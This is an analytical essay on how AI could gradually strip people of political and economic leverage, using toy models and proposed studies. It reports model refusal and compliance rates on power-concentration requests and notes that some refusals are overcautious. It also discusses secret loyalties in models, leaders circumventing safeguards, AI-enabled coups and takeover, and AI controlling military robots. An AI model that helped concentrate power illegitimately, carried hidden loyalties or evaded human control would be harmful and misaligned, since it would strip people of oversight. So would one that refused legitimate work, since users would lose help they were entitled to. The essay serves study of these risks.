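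*Superintelligence Strategy* devotes only a few sentences to the idea and leaves open details that matter a lot. In a country of 50 million people, one key would hardly matter, so keyholders would need something like a union. Anyone who lived on the rent from her key would also struggle to go without it for long, just as workers without a strike fund struggle to go without wages.

She might prefer to sell her key. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly all its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, which helped a small group of buyers gain control of much of the country's industry. A law could forbid people to sell their keys, but leasing them out for 30 years would have much the same effect.

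The government would also decide which computers needed a key. If it exempted the 5 per cent of chips that ran the police and the army, a strike by keyholders could close offices and factories while the surveillance cameras stayed on.

Some kinds of key would also be more secure than others. If the keys were entries in a government database, an official could delete them. Manufacturers might instead build the lock into the chips, so that a chip wouldn't run without a code known only to the citizen. The government would then have to break the lock, replace the chips or force people to reveal their codes. It could eventually do any of these, but not quickly or in secret.

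### Bargaining over data

People also have information that AI companies want. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their data and let trusted organisations negotiate for them. These organisations could ask for payment, reports on how companies use the data, or limits on what companies do with the resulting AI.

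The proposal starts from an old problem in economics, which is that information can cost a lot to produce but almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Suppose 20 news agencies cover the same election, and an AI company would lose £100 million a year if it had no fresh reporting. If one agency refuses to sell, the company loses almost nothing, because it can buy the story from the other 19, which have an incentive to undercut one another. If all 20 bargain together, they can ask for up to £100 million a year.

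Competition law may treat such a group as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare this kind of bargaining lawful. They also want producers to block the ways companies could get the data without negotiating. Information producers would thus need the state to let them bargain together, and often to stop companies from copying what they had withheld.

They think giving everyone information doesn't solve the problem, because the organisations with the most capital can make the most use of it.

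All this assumes that AI companies will keep needing new information from people, and nobody knows how long they will. A newspaper can't use its archive as leverage over a company that already has a copy, unless a court orders the company to stop using it. Some AI systems can also learn without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. This kind of learning works best where a computer can check the result, as it can in games, mathematics and much of programming.

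A computer can't work out by itself what a minister told a reporter this morning or how a patient is responding to a new drug. Information like this should keep its value for longer, though sensors and AI agents that deal directly with people may eventually collect a lot of it. A reporter with good sources may therefore still have leverage over AI companies long after a translator has lost it.

### An AI delegate for everyone

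Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. It might read every bill before parliament, warn its user about any clause that affects her and draft a letter to her representative. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that AI agents owe their users duties like those a lawyer owes a client. The agents would have to be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest and keep their users reasonably informed.

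A delegate gives its user nothing new to withhold. In the game, it makes protest easier, which helps only if the government still needs her. But it could help people use leverage that is spread among many of them. For example, a million keyholders might each be willing to strike if enough of the others did. Their delegates could collect promises to strike that take effect only once 500,000 people have signed, so nobody has to go first.

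People would also need to be sure that the delegate was on their side. Davidson considers a future in which users prefer AI that flatters them and companies stop offering AI that tells users hard truths. One person replying to him asks why truthful AI advisers would help much, given how often political leaders already choose bad human advisers.

A government can also cut off access to AI. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, the US government restricted it because someone had found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. Users around the world got it back on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The restriction didn't target political activity, but a government could use similar powers against delegates that organise its opponents.

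People could protect themselves by running freely available AI models on their own computers. Vincent and colleagues warn that the best commercial models may stay ahead of these open models, and that people need capital to make full use of them. A citizen's AI delegate might then have to argue with a much better one working for a ministry.

### AI that refuses orders

Soldiers and officials have sometimes refused their rulers' orders, and AI developers can try to build machines that refuse too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution setting out the values it wants its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage that likens Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it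 to.

If this worked, it would protect people without a court's help. But the AI would be the one withholding its labour, so people couldn't use that as leverage however they chose, for example by having Claude strike for better pensions.

The evidence on whether models refuse is mixed. In March 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall tested five leading models for *The Dictatorship Eval* on 138 scenarios, such as designing a system to disrupt protests and identify their organisers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted all the direct requests, and Google's resisted most. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek complied with nearly 80 per cent. In the hardest tests, where the request looked innocent and only its context revealed the purpose, all five complied almost every time.

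Hall reports in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic has since started to train and test its models on these scenarios, and that its later model Opus 4.8 did better on them. But a model can improve on scenarios it has practised without becoming much harder to misuse, so Hall wants future tests to use secret scenarios.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests to gain power or reduce someone else's. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, but 23.6 per cent of requests to take it from someone else. The refusal rate for taking power ranged from 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

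These refusal rates are less alarming than they look, because none of the requests specified harmful or illegal means. Someone who wants her boss's job is also trying to take power from another person, and most of us wouldn't want an AI to refuse to help her. The tests also recorded only each model's first response to a single message, with its reasoning mode switched off, whereas a determined official could try again.

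Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That might slow a plot in which AIs pass orders to other AIs, unless the AI giving the orders pretended to be human.

A plotter can also choose the most obedient model. The 24 models refused between about 1 per cent and about 35 per cent of requests. A safe model offers little protection if a ruler can switch to a compliant one.

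Machines and soldiers also differ in how they refuse. If 30 per cent of an army of 100,000 won't shoot at a crowd, the ruler still has 70,000 soldiers, but he also faces a mutiny. If his robots all run the same model, they will tend to refuse together or obey together. This could make refusal far more powerful than it has ever been among humans, but the ruler would need to change only one model to overcome it, instead of persuading or replacing 30,000 soldiers.

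So it matters a great deal who can change the model. Hall thinks that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get round its safeguards. Such people could also build in the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't specify who has to approve changes to the constitution. But he thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend, because it needs to change as people learn more. Keeping it easy to amend lets the company correct its rules, but also lets the company remove them.

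Even a model that obeys nobody blindly raises the question of who should be able to veto an elected government's decisions. Early in 2026 Amodei set firm limits on the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall recounts that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Some people would welcome such a veto if they feared their government, but others would object to a private company having one over a government they had elected.

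Kulveit sees a related problem in deciding whom a government's AI should serve. If it serves the state in general, he expects officials to end up rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, though he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

### Which rights would hold against the state?

If an AI company cheats a woman out of her shares, she can sue, because the court doesn't work for the company. If her government takes the shares, she needs judges and police willing to act against it. A right protects people only if someone other than the offender can enforce it, or if the offender can't easily override it.

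| Source of leverage | What people could withhold | How a hostile government could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and endowments | Votes at company meetings and new investment | Pass a law to seize or tax them |
| Computing keys in a database | Computing power | Delete the keys |
| Computing keys built into chips | Computing power | Replace the chips or force people to reveal their codes |
| Published work and data | Permission to use it | Stop enforcing copyright |
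| Information people have kept secret | The information itself | Spy on them or force them to reveal it |
| AI delegates | Nothing new, but they help people act together | Restrict access to the AI |
| AI systems that refuse orders | Nothing, because the AI does the refusing | Retrain the AI or switch to another |

Shares, database keys and copyright depend on a state that already honours its citizens' claims. They could be very useful there, especially against companies, but they can't protect people from a government that has stopped honouring those claims.

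One advantage of ownership is that rich people need property rights too, so a government that cancels small investors' shares may frighten wealthy investors whose support it needs. But the government can write a law that affects only small investors, much as Hungary singled out one kind of pension account.

Locked chips, secrets and AI refusals can work against a hostile government, at least for a while. But people may need a cooperative government to set up the locked chips and the refusals. Chip makers are unlikely to give every citizen a key unless a law requires it, and developers have to choose to train AI to refuse.

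### Why the date matters

People can demand a new right most effectively while the government still needs them for something else. Take the imaginary government that mainly needed workers. It gave way to protests only if L, the value of its citizens' loyalty, was above 1. L was 1.4, of which labour and taxes made up 0.8. Suppose the value of labour and taxes falls by 0.1 a year, and that computing keys would add 0.5 to L because the government would need its citizens' chips.

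After three years, L is 1.1. If people win the keys then, L jumps to 1.6 and never falls below 1.1, even when their labour is worth nothing. If they wait two more years, L has fallen to 0.9 and the government refuses to give them the keys, though the keys would have been worth just as much. L then keeps falling until it reaches 0.6.

These invented numbers probably make it look too easy. If the keys are worth more to the government than the benefit in the original game, it may refuse to hand them over even when L is 1.1. A government that sees its dependence falling also has a reason to offer a smaller concession and keep its freedom, as Hyundai did when its workers asked for protection from robots.

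Acting early is also risky, because people may secure the wrong kind of right. Russia handed out its privatisation vouchers before it had reliable courts or share registers to protect small owners. Davidson would generally rather respond to gradual disempowerment once people can see how it is unfolding. Many details of a computing key or an endowment would also be easier to get right later.

But some of these options expire whether or not anyone understands them yet. Building a lock into a chip at the factory is much cheaper than replacing millions of chips in data centres, and a newspaper can't withhold an article that an AI company has already copied.

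## Do the counter-forces act in time, or fade before they are needed?

In the computing keys example, people who asked in the third year got a lasting source of leverage, and people who waited until the fifth got nothing. Resistance to AI as a whole may have a similar deadline. Sceptics expect people to resist harder as the damage becomes obvious. If the dependence claim is right, people will also have less leverage by then, so the outcome depends on whether their effort grows faster than their leverage shrinks.

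### A model of resistance that runs down

We made a small model with invented numbers to illustrate this race. Let x be the share of their leverage that people have lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Let a be the share they would lose each year if nobody resisted, so a = 0.04 means four percentage points a year. Let k be the strength of resistance.

In the sceptics' balancing loop, people fight harder the more they lose, and nothing weakens them. The yearly change in x is then

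dx/dt = a − kx

If k is 0.2 and a is 0.04, resistance cancels the push when x reaches 0.2, and the loss stops there. If a is 0.06, the loss stops at 0.3. As long as a is below k, it stops short of 1.

The dependence claim adds that people need leverage to resist, and they have only 1 − x of it left:

dx/dt = a − kx(1 − x)

This is the crude formula from earlier, which multiplies motive (x) by leverage (1 − x). Resistance is weak at first because people have little to complain about. It peaks at x = 0.5, where it can offset a push of 0.05 a year, and is weak again by the end because people have little left to withhold.

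When a is 0.04, the loss stops near x = 0.28. If a shock raised x to 0.6, people would regain leverage until x returned to 0.28. If it raised x past about 0.72, they would be too weak to stop the loss and would eventually lose all their leverage. When a is 0.06, the push is stronger than resistance even at its peak, so the loss never stops.

The same equation, with slightly different numbers, can therefore produce either the middle or the strong version of the dependence claim. In both, resistance weakens as people lose leverage, but they lose about a quarter of it in the middle version and all of it in the strong one.

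Ecologists use the same equation for fishing. Suppose a lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock grows fastest, by 50 tonnes a year, when it is at 500 tonnes. If the stock starts at 1,000 tonnes and boats take 40 tonnes a year, it settles at about 720 tonnes, but if they take 60, the fish eventually disappear. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) includes a related model of over-harvesting, in which the stock collapses to almost nothing once the harvest passes a critical level.

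In the model, a slowdown in the loss of leverage can also be misleading. With a = 0.06, people lose all their leverage in about 51 years, but the loss is slowest in the middle, when resistance is almost strong enough to stop it. They take 16 years to reach x = 0.4 and another 19 to reach 0.6. In year 25 they are losing only about one percentage point a year, down from six at the start. An observer that year might reasonably conclude that resistance was working, even though people would lose the rest of their leverage over the next 26 years.

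### If some leverage doesn't come from work

Pensioners and Brazil's illiterate voters suggest that people have some residual leverage. Let f be its share of all the leverage people have today. We then have to read x as the share of their work-based leverage that people have lost, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = a − kx(1 − (1 − f)x)

If f is 0.5 and a is 0.06, the loss stops near x = 0.37. Even if people had lost all the leverage that comes from work, their resistance would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year, more than the push of 0.06, so they would start to regain some. In general, total loss can't last if f is greater than a/k, which is 0.3 here.

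A smaller f may still help. If f = 0.2, the loss stops at x = 0.5, but people pushed past x = 0.75 lose the rest. If f = 0.1, the loss never stops.

| What resistance needs (k = 0.2) | Slower push (a = 0.04) | Faster push (a = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Motive only | Loss stops at 0.20 | Loss stops at 0.30 |
| Motive and leverage, all of it from work | Stops near 0.28, unless already past 0.72 | Never stops |
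| Motive and leverage, half of it residual | Stops near 0.23 | Stops near 0.37 |

These results may be too optimistic, because the model gives some value to even a little leverage. In the earlier game, the government that mainly needed workers stopped making concessions once their labour was worthless, even though their loyalty had kept 43 per cent of its value. If real governments behave like that, an f of 0.43 might not protect anyone.

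### Reacting late and reacting early

So far the model has assumed that people react at once. But statistics come out late and movements take time to organise, so suppose instead that people fight as hard as the losses of some years ago would justify. With a at 0.04 and a lag of five years, the loss overshoots to about 0.35 and then settles back to 0.28. With the same push but a lag of eleven years, people have already lost 44 per cent of their leverage before anyone reacts. When they finally fight hard, they have too little left to stop the loss.

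*A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) presents a larger model of a society, in which complexity, disorder and pressure feed one another while resilience and legitimacy hold them back. In one scenario, the stabilising effects are weak and late, and the destabilising effects are stronger. The society becomes unstable early and then gets worse faster, but we can't tell how much of the harm comes from the delay because the strengths of the effects also change.

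People can also react before they have lost anything, as Jedlička expects. Suppose they see what is coming and always fight as if x were 0.1 higher than it is. With a at 0.06, the loss then stops at 0.4, whereas without this foresight it never stopped. Modest foresight can therefore help as much as a fair amount of residual leverage.

However, foresight could increase the pressure to automate as well as the resistance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train anyone to do it and young people have less reason to learn it. This makes automation more likely and more necessary.

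The push may also grow as people lose leverage, since companies that replace workers have more money for lobbying. If the push, a, rises steadily from 0.04 when x is 0 to 0.06 when x is 1, the loss stops at 0.4 instead of 0.28, and the point of no return falls from 0.72 to 0.5. A further loss of 0.1 would then be enough to reach that point, compared with 0.44 if a stayed at 0.04.

### What the model leaves out

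Nobody knows the real values of a, k or f, or has a good way to measure x, so we can't use the model to predict what will happen, only to identify which facts would matter.

It also treats humanity as one group with one level of leverage. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI spreads fairly uniformly, although the United States, the European Union and China have very different laws and institutions. He thinks Europe's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb the shock. If so, x might stop at 0.2 in Denmark and reach 0.9 somewhere else. Other countries could then copy Denmark, or Denmark could fall behind countries that had automated more and come under pressure to follow them.

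In the model, resistance is also always aimed at keeping people in charge of decisions, but the 2026 votes against data centres did little to achieve that.

Finally, the model leaves out the strain of rapid change itself. In some systems, according to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a change that would be harmless if it came slowly can cause a collapse if it comes fast enough. For example, a court that hears 1,000 cases a year can handle 10,000 extra cases over several decades, but not in one spring.

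### Can people fix the problem as it appears?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that most work on the problem can wait. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will be trying to make sure that it is too late. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, gives people years to watch what is happening, and they could use advanced AI to help them respond. He adds that if it ever threatened to leave everyone powerless, everyone would have an extremely strong incentive to stop it.

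That last point is about the motive to resist, which does not guarantee the means. In the model, people who have lost nine-tenths of their leverage have nine times as much motive as people who have lost one-tenth, but their resistance is just as weak.

Davidson's point about time is better. With a at 0.06, x takes about 43 years to reach 0.72. If people could reduce a to 0.04 at any time before then, x would fall back to 0.28. This would get harder the longer they waited, since by year 43 they would have little more than a quarter of their leverage left to demand it. Still, four decades is a long time to notice a problem, whereas with a at 0.2 they would have only about four and a half years.

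*Disempowerment spirals* explains why waiting is risky even when change is slow. If a gang takes over a city by bribing police and frightening witnesses, each success makes the next harder to prevent. The point of no return usually comes well before the victim is completely powerless, so the essay recommends containing such problems early.

The essay also divides the ability to respond into working out what is wrong, coordinating with others and carrying out a solution. Davidson's hope that AI will help applies best to the first two. The dependence claim is mostly about the third, because people who understand the problem and agree on what to do may still have nothing to withhold as leverage.

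Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines hundreds of executives, officials and company owners who don't expect to die and adopt beliefs that justify handing control to AI. Many deny that they are losing anything and take warnings as personal attacks. In the model, this would keep motive low even as x rose. He finds the story more convincing than he expected, but he still thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely.

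### How fast will AI replace people?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years.

Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after its invention. Electricity spread slowly too. Factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, which gained them little. They benefited much more once they redesigned their buildings around many small motors, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

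If they are right, a is small. At a = 0.02, the loss stops near x = 0.11, and people would pass the point of no return only after losing almost nine-tenths of their leverage.

But organisations change slowly partly because their staff need retraining and can object. A new firm with ten employees and thousands of AI agents has few people to retrain or persuade. As AI replaces staff, the next round of automation may go faster, so this counter-force could weaken in the same way as strikes.

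Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake and want to know how to make drug trials faster. Similar reforms to AI regulation could speed up both AI adoption and resistance to it. A regulator could approve AI systems in a month instead of three years, but it could also find and ban a dangerous system in a month.

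Others expect much faster change. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years, and that people would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If a century's progress took ten years, a parliament elected for five would have to deal with fifty years' worth, but its members would still need as long as before to hold hearings and read bills.

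### Slow politics

Lawmakers already struggle to keep up with AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal barely covered.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 many of them closed schools and businesses within weeks of the first local Covid deaths. But people could see hospitals filling up then, whereas replacing 500 tax clerks with AI doesn't cause a visible crisis.

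*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this difference could be fatal. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden risks. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and the time of expert staff. For example, an economist who could have forecast a slow disaster leaves because urgent work keeps interrupting her. Officials then find human judgement too slow and hand more decisions to AI, so they get even less practice at deciding for themselves.

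In Sahoo's simulations, humans' capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Measures such as letting people contest AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These estimates follow from the simulations' assumptions, not from measurements of any real government.

Measures that seem only to delay the outcome may be just short of the strength needed to prevent it. In our small model with a = 0.06, resistance of strength k = 0.2 slows the loss without stopping it, but at k = 0.25 the loss stops at 0.4.

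Sahoo proposes giving institutions that work on prevention a constitutionally protected budget that politicians could change only with a supermajority. This would stop them from raiding it during the next crisis. It would also waste some money in quiet years, which he accepts in order to keep people able to govern.

### Gains that outlast the leverage behind them

People can use the leverage they have now to win lasting gains, such as a protected budget. In the model, these gains increase f, but the historical evidence on how long they survive is mixed.

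German workers won new rights at the height of their power after the First World War and began to lose them within five years, once that power had faded. In November 1918, six days after the Kaiser's abdication, employers who feared a revolution recognised the unions and accepted an eight-hour day with no cut in pay. The constitution of 1919 protected the right to form unions. By the end of 1923, hyperinflation had wiped out the unions' funds, and a government decree allowed many employers to return to longer days. In May 1933 the Nazis occupied union offices across the country and arrested the unions' leaders.

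Other gains last because they are hard to repeal. To repeal an amendment to the US constitution, 38 of the 50 states have to agree, so any 13 states can block it, even the smallest 13, which have less than 5 per cent of the population.

That doesn't guarantee anyone will enforce the amendment. The Fifteenth Amendment has barred states from denying people the vote because of race since 1870. It did little for Black southerners once their states had shut them out of the polls, but it gave Congress a legal basis for the Voting Rights Act in 1965. A right on paper can thus do almost nothing for decades and still help people once someone powerful is willing to enforce it.

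Governments can also weaken a constitution without amending it. The party that won Poland's 2015 election lacked the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. But the president refused to swear in judges whom the previous parliament had chosen for the constitutional court, and the government refused to publish some of the court's rulings. Voters removed the government in 2023, but its successor has struggled to repair the courts, partly because the president can veto new laws.

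AI could make a constitution much harder to ignore. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a government that trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, and gives it authority over the country's military and police robots. The government keeps copies of the original AI in several places and uses them to check that later versions still have the same goals. Citizens' rights would then no longer depend on whether human soldiers and officials were willing to uphold them.

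If it worked, this would answer the dependence claim more completely than any other proposal. But people would have to get the constitution right the first time, since they might be unable to correct a badly written clause. They would also need enough leverage at the start to decide what it said. A dictator could use the same method to protect a constitution that gave citizens no rights.

### Losses that are just as hard to reverse

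The model assumes that people can win back lost leverage. If they can only stop further losses, temporary shocks become much more dangerous. Suppose x has settled at 0.28 with a at 0.04, and an arms race then raises a to 0.1 for five years, which brings x to 0.54. If people can win back leverage, x then drifts back to 0.28. Otherwise it stays at 0.54, and a second arms race of the same length raises it to 0.83, past the point of no return.

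People may struggle to recover lost skills. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material for nuclear warheads called Fogbank. When it needed more some years later, most of the experts had retired or left and the records were poor. The government spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make it again. It succeeded, but it had a large budget and a strong reason to try.

Park, Kim and Han (2026) model this kind of loss in *The enrichment paradox*. They assume that people need some skill to learn more, that learning takes practice, and that people forget what they don't use. They cite a study in which doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks found 21 per cent fewer growths when they worked without it. In the model, people who delegate nearly everything lose nearly all their skill and recover it extremely slowly, even if the AI disappears.

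Park and colleagues' equation is less bleak than their description of it. According to the equation, people who stopped using AI completely would go from no skill to half of full skill in about a twentieth of the recovery timescale that they give. Persuading people to stop may be harder. Park and colleagues estimate that requiring people to do a fifth of tasks without AI would preserve much of their skill. Such a requirement would be far easier to introduce before people had lost the skill.

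Some choices also become permanent because everyone else has adapted to them. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's railways, which used tracks of different widths until an 1846 law settled on one. Once companies had built thousands of miles of track and the trains to fit, switching would have been enormously expensive. If hospitals, courts and tax offices all redesign their work around AI systems that exchange decisions directly, a single office that wanted to put people back in charge might no longer be able to work with the others.

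Many of the worst losses of the past were eventually reversed. German unions re-formed after the Allies defeated the Nazis, and Black southerners regained the vote after about seventy years. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the cruellest systems in history relied on people, so those people kept some influence, and the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Forethought adds that a ruler with advanced AI might prevent rebellion, live indefinitely or shape the values of the next generation. With no rival abroad, such a ruler might never face the kind of war, revolt or succession crisis that gave people another chance in the past.

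## What evidence would settle the disagreement?

Worried people and sceptics agree on much of what has happened so far but disagree about what will happen once governments and employers need people less. The most useful evidence therefore comes from places where that need has already begun to fall.

| What to watch | If the dependence claim is right | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes where AI can do the strikers' work | Workers win less, and politicians don't make up for it | Workers may win less, but voters get them protection by law |
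| Policy in places that lose a lot of work to AI | Politicians follow local opinion less closely, even if turnout holds up | Politicians follow local opinion as closely as before |
| Rules whose supporters lose economic weight | Governments repeal them or stop enforcing them | The rules survive, and officials enforce them even when it is costly |
| People outside paid work | Governments treat them worse as fewer working people are left to defend them | They keep their benefits for as long as they can vote |
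| Automated policing of protests | Governments ignore protests that they once had to answer | Voters and courts limit it, and protests go on winning concessions |

Strikes are the weakest of these tests, because many sceptics already expect them to fail against capable machines and rely on votes instead. Continued elections would not be enough to settle the disagreement, because Sahoo, who is on the worried side, also predicts that people will keep electing representatives, who will then approve whatever the algorithms recommend.

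Evidence is most useful where the two sides' predictions differ most. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that politicians will still follow public opinion in towns that have lost a lot of work to AI, and a worried person thinks the chance is 20 per cent. If politicians do still follow it, someone who began undecided should become about 78 per cent confident that the sceptic is right. A second, independent result of equal strength would raise this to about 92 per cent.

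### Why most current evidence fits both views

A hundred more American towns could ban data centres in 2027 without telling us much, because both sides expect early resistance to do well.

When few people complain, it is hard to tell whether they are content or have given up. Surveys could help distinguish the two. If 70 per cent of people in a town with few complaints want a decision reversed, but only 10 per cent think complaining would work, contentment doesn't explain their silence. They may still have more power than they think, as East Germans did until 1989.

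New laws that keep humans in charge may not bind anyone in practice, so they may be weak evidence for the sceptics. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more money a restriction costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. An insurer might employ a doctor to approve 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 96 seconds for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of the ways AI could end human control, argues that people could keep formal authority after losing any real influence.

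Prosperity also fits both views. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay rich, perhaps through state payments or shares, while AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. Generous benefits would therefore be evidence that people are comfortable, but to judge their influence we would also need to know whether they could get the benefits changed.

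### Studies that could separate the two sides

To find out whether AI weakens strikes, researchers could compare what share of their main demands unions won in contract talks, for jobs that AI can largely do and jobs that it can't, before and after capable AI arrived. They would need to include talks that ended without a strike, because workers who expect to lose don't strike. A federal mediation service has records of these talks, since American unions and employers generally have to notify it when they want to change an expiring contract.

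The main difficulty is that some exposed industries, such as newspapers, are struggling for other reasons and would concede less anyway. Researchers should therefore also estimate how much output each employer could maintain without its workers. If unions won less only where employers could maintain most of their output, that would count against the view that strikes will stay effective. If unions won as much as ever even at those employers, the dependence claim would have failed in the cases where it was most likely to hold.

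This study would need about 350 negotiations, split evenly between exposed and unexposed jobs, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in union success from 60 to 45 per cent. Comparing both groups before and after AI arrived would take about four times as many.

A study of political responsiveness could use the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey that asks people how they would vote on bills before Congress. Researchers could compare the answers in each district with its representative's votes to see whether they match less closely where AI takes over the most work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited by the American think tank Brookings, examine which places are most exposed to AI. Outside the United States, Chueri and Törnberg's collection of parliamentary speeches could show whether members from exposed areas start to raise their voters' concerns more or less often.

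Exposed workers tend to be well paid, and politicians may already listen to them more, so researchers should compare each district with its own past. They should measure exposure by the jobs people did before ChatGPT, not by complaints about AI. Jedlička notes that the public's view of who caused a layoff can matter more politically than the true cause.

Suppose that a 10-point rise in local support for a bill used to make a representative 6 points more likely to vote for it. If this effect fell to 2 points in the districts that lost the most work, while turnout held up, that would count heavily against sceptics of the dependence claim. If it stayed at 6, the claim would look weaker, but it would not be refuted, because a government that needs workers elsewhere may still protect a town without work.

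American counties are a good place to start studying what happens when a government's revenue shifts away from its own people. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres already bring in around a third of local revenue. Researchers could compare counties that won a large data centre with the runners-up for the same project, which were presumably similar. Council minutes and budgets would show how often the council sided with residents when they disagreed with the data centre's owner.

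New revenue also pays for better schools and lower taxes, which may give residents less to complain about, so the study should count disputes rather than satisfied residents. If councils sided with residents less often as the data centres' share of revenue rose, that would count against the sceptics. If they sided with residents as often as the runners-up did, that would count against the worried view.

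Counties answer to state courts and have no army, so researchers should look at countries too. Ireland's corporation tax, much of it from a few American companies, rose from about a tenth of tax revenue in 2014 to more than a quarter in 2024. A similar comparison would test whether Irish governments became less responsive to voters than those of other small, rich European countries.

The history of coal mining could show what happens to protective rules when their supporters become less important. The United States had about 170,000 coal miners in the mid-1980s and about 45,000 by 2023. One federal agency inspects both coal mines and other mines, where employment held up better, and publishes its inspections and fines. If fines for equally serious violations fell in coal mines compared with other mines, that would support the worried view, while steady enforcement would support the sceptics.

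But the miners' opponents, the coal companies, lost economic power too, whereas AI companies are likely to grow richer as workers lose leverage. Evidence that mine safety rules survived would therefore be less reassuring than it looks, and evidence that they decayed would be quite alarming.

Virginia offers a way to study automated policing in a democracy. The state effectively banned local police from using facial recognition in July 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. Researchers could use public records of protests to compare Virginia with neighbouring states before, during and after the ban, measuring how large the protests were and how often officials made concessions. They would also need to include cities that changed their own rules, because the ban lasted only a year and the huge protests of 2020 were fading everywhere at the time.

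If protests became smaller and achieved less where police had the technology, sceptics could no longer assume that protest will keep its force for as long as people can vote. If the technology made no difference, people who worry about AI disempowerment would have to explain why an elected government can't use these tools as China's government has. Researchers would also have to check that police actually used the technology at protests.

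### Measuring leverage instead of AI use

A few numbers to check every year would make the disagreement easier to settle, but Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted ones exist. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, of major company decisions, and of popular films, music and writing. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of laws and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by such concerns, aims to collect such indicators.

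Most of these numbers track how much people use AI, which may be a poor measure of their power. The LessWrong post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They may simply be getting more done. AI's role in security forces is an exception, because it directly affects whether a ruler needs people who could refuse an order.

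Moon and Boudreaux propose counting the groups of people or AI systems that can settle a decision together. Suppose a five-member panel decides planning appeals by majority vote. Any three members can settle a case, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, nine of those ten groups include at least one AI. If they take three, the two remaining humans can no longer settle a case without an AI's agreement.

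This comes closer to leverage, because a member whose agreement the others need can withhold it. But a panel of five humans would get a perfect score even if an AI chose which cases they saw. Moon and Boudreaux list such agenda control as a separate way for people to lose influence.

The human members may also approve whatever the AI recommends, which the LessWrong post treats as a sign of disempowerment. One way to test for this is to plant mistakes in the AI's recommendations and count how many the members catch. A commenter on the post warns that catching mistakes isn't enough, because an organisation may be slow to correct them or may avoid acting for fear of legal liability.

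*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several mathematical definitions of power that computer scientists have proposed. One, called POWER, averages how well someone could do across all the goals she might have. It doesn't distinguish control from luck, so a citizen who receives a large payment whatever she does would score highly.

Another definition, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions change what happens next. If a government always gives way when people protest and never otherwise, their choice to protest has one bit of influence, and if it does the same thing either way, the choice has none. If it gives way 60 per cent of the time after a protest and 40 per cent of the time without one, the figure is only about 0.03 bits. This is close to what we want to know, but it ignores whether people can get the result they prefer. Someone whose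 actions had enormous effects would have enormous empowerment in this sense, even with no idea which action would cause which effect.

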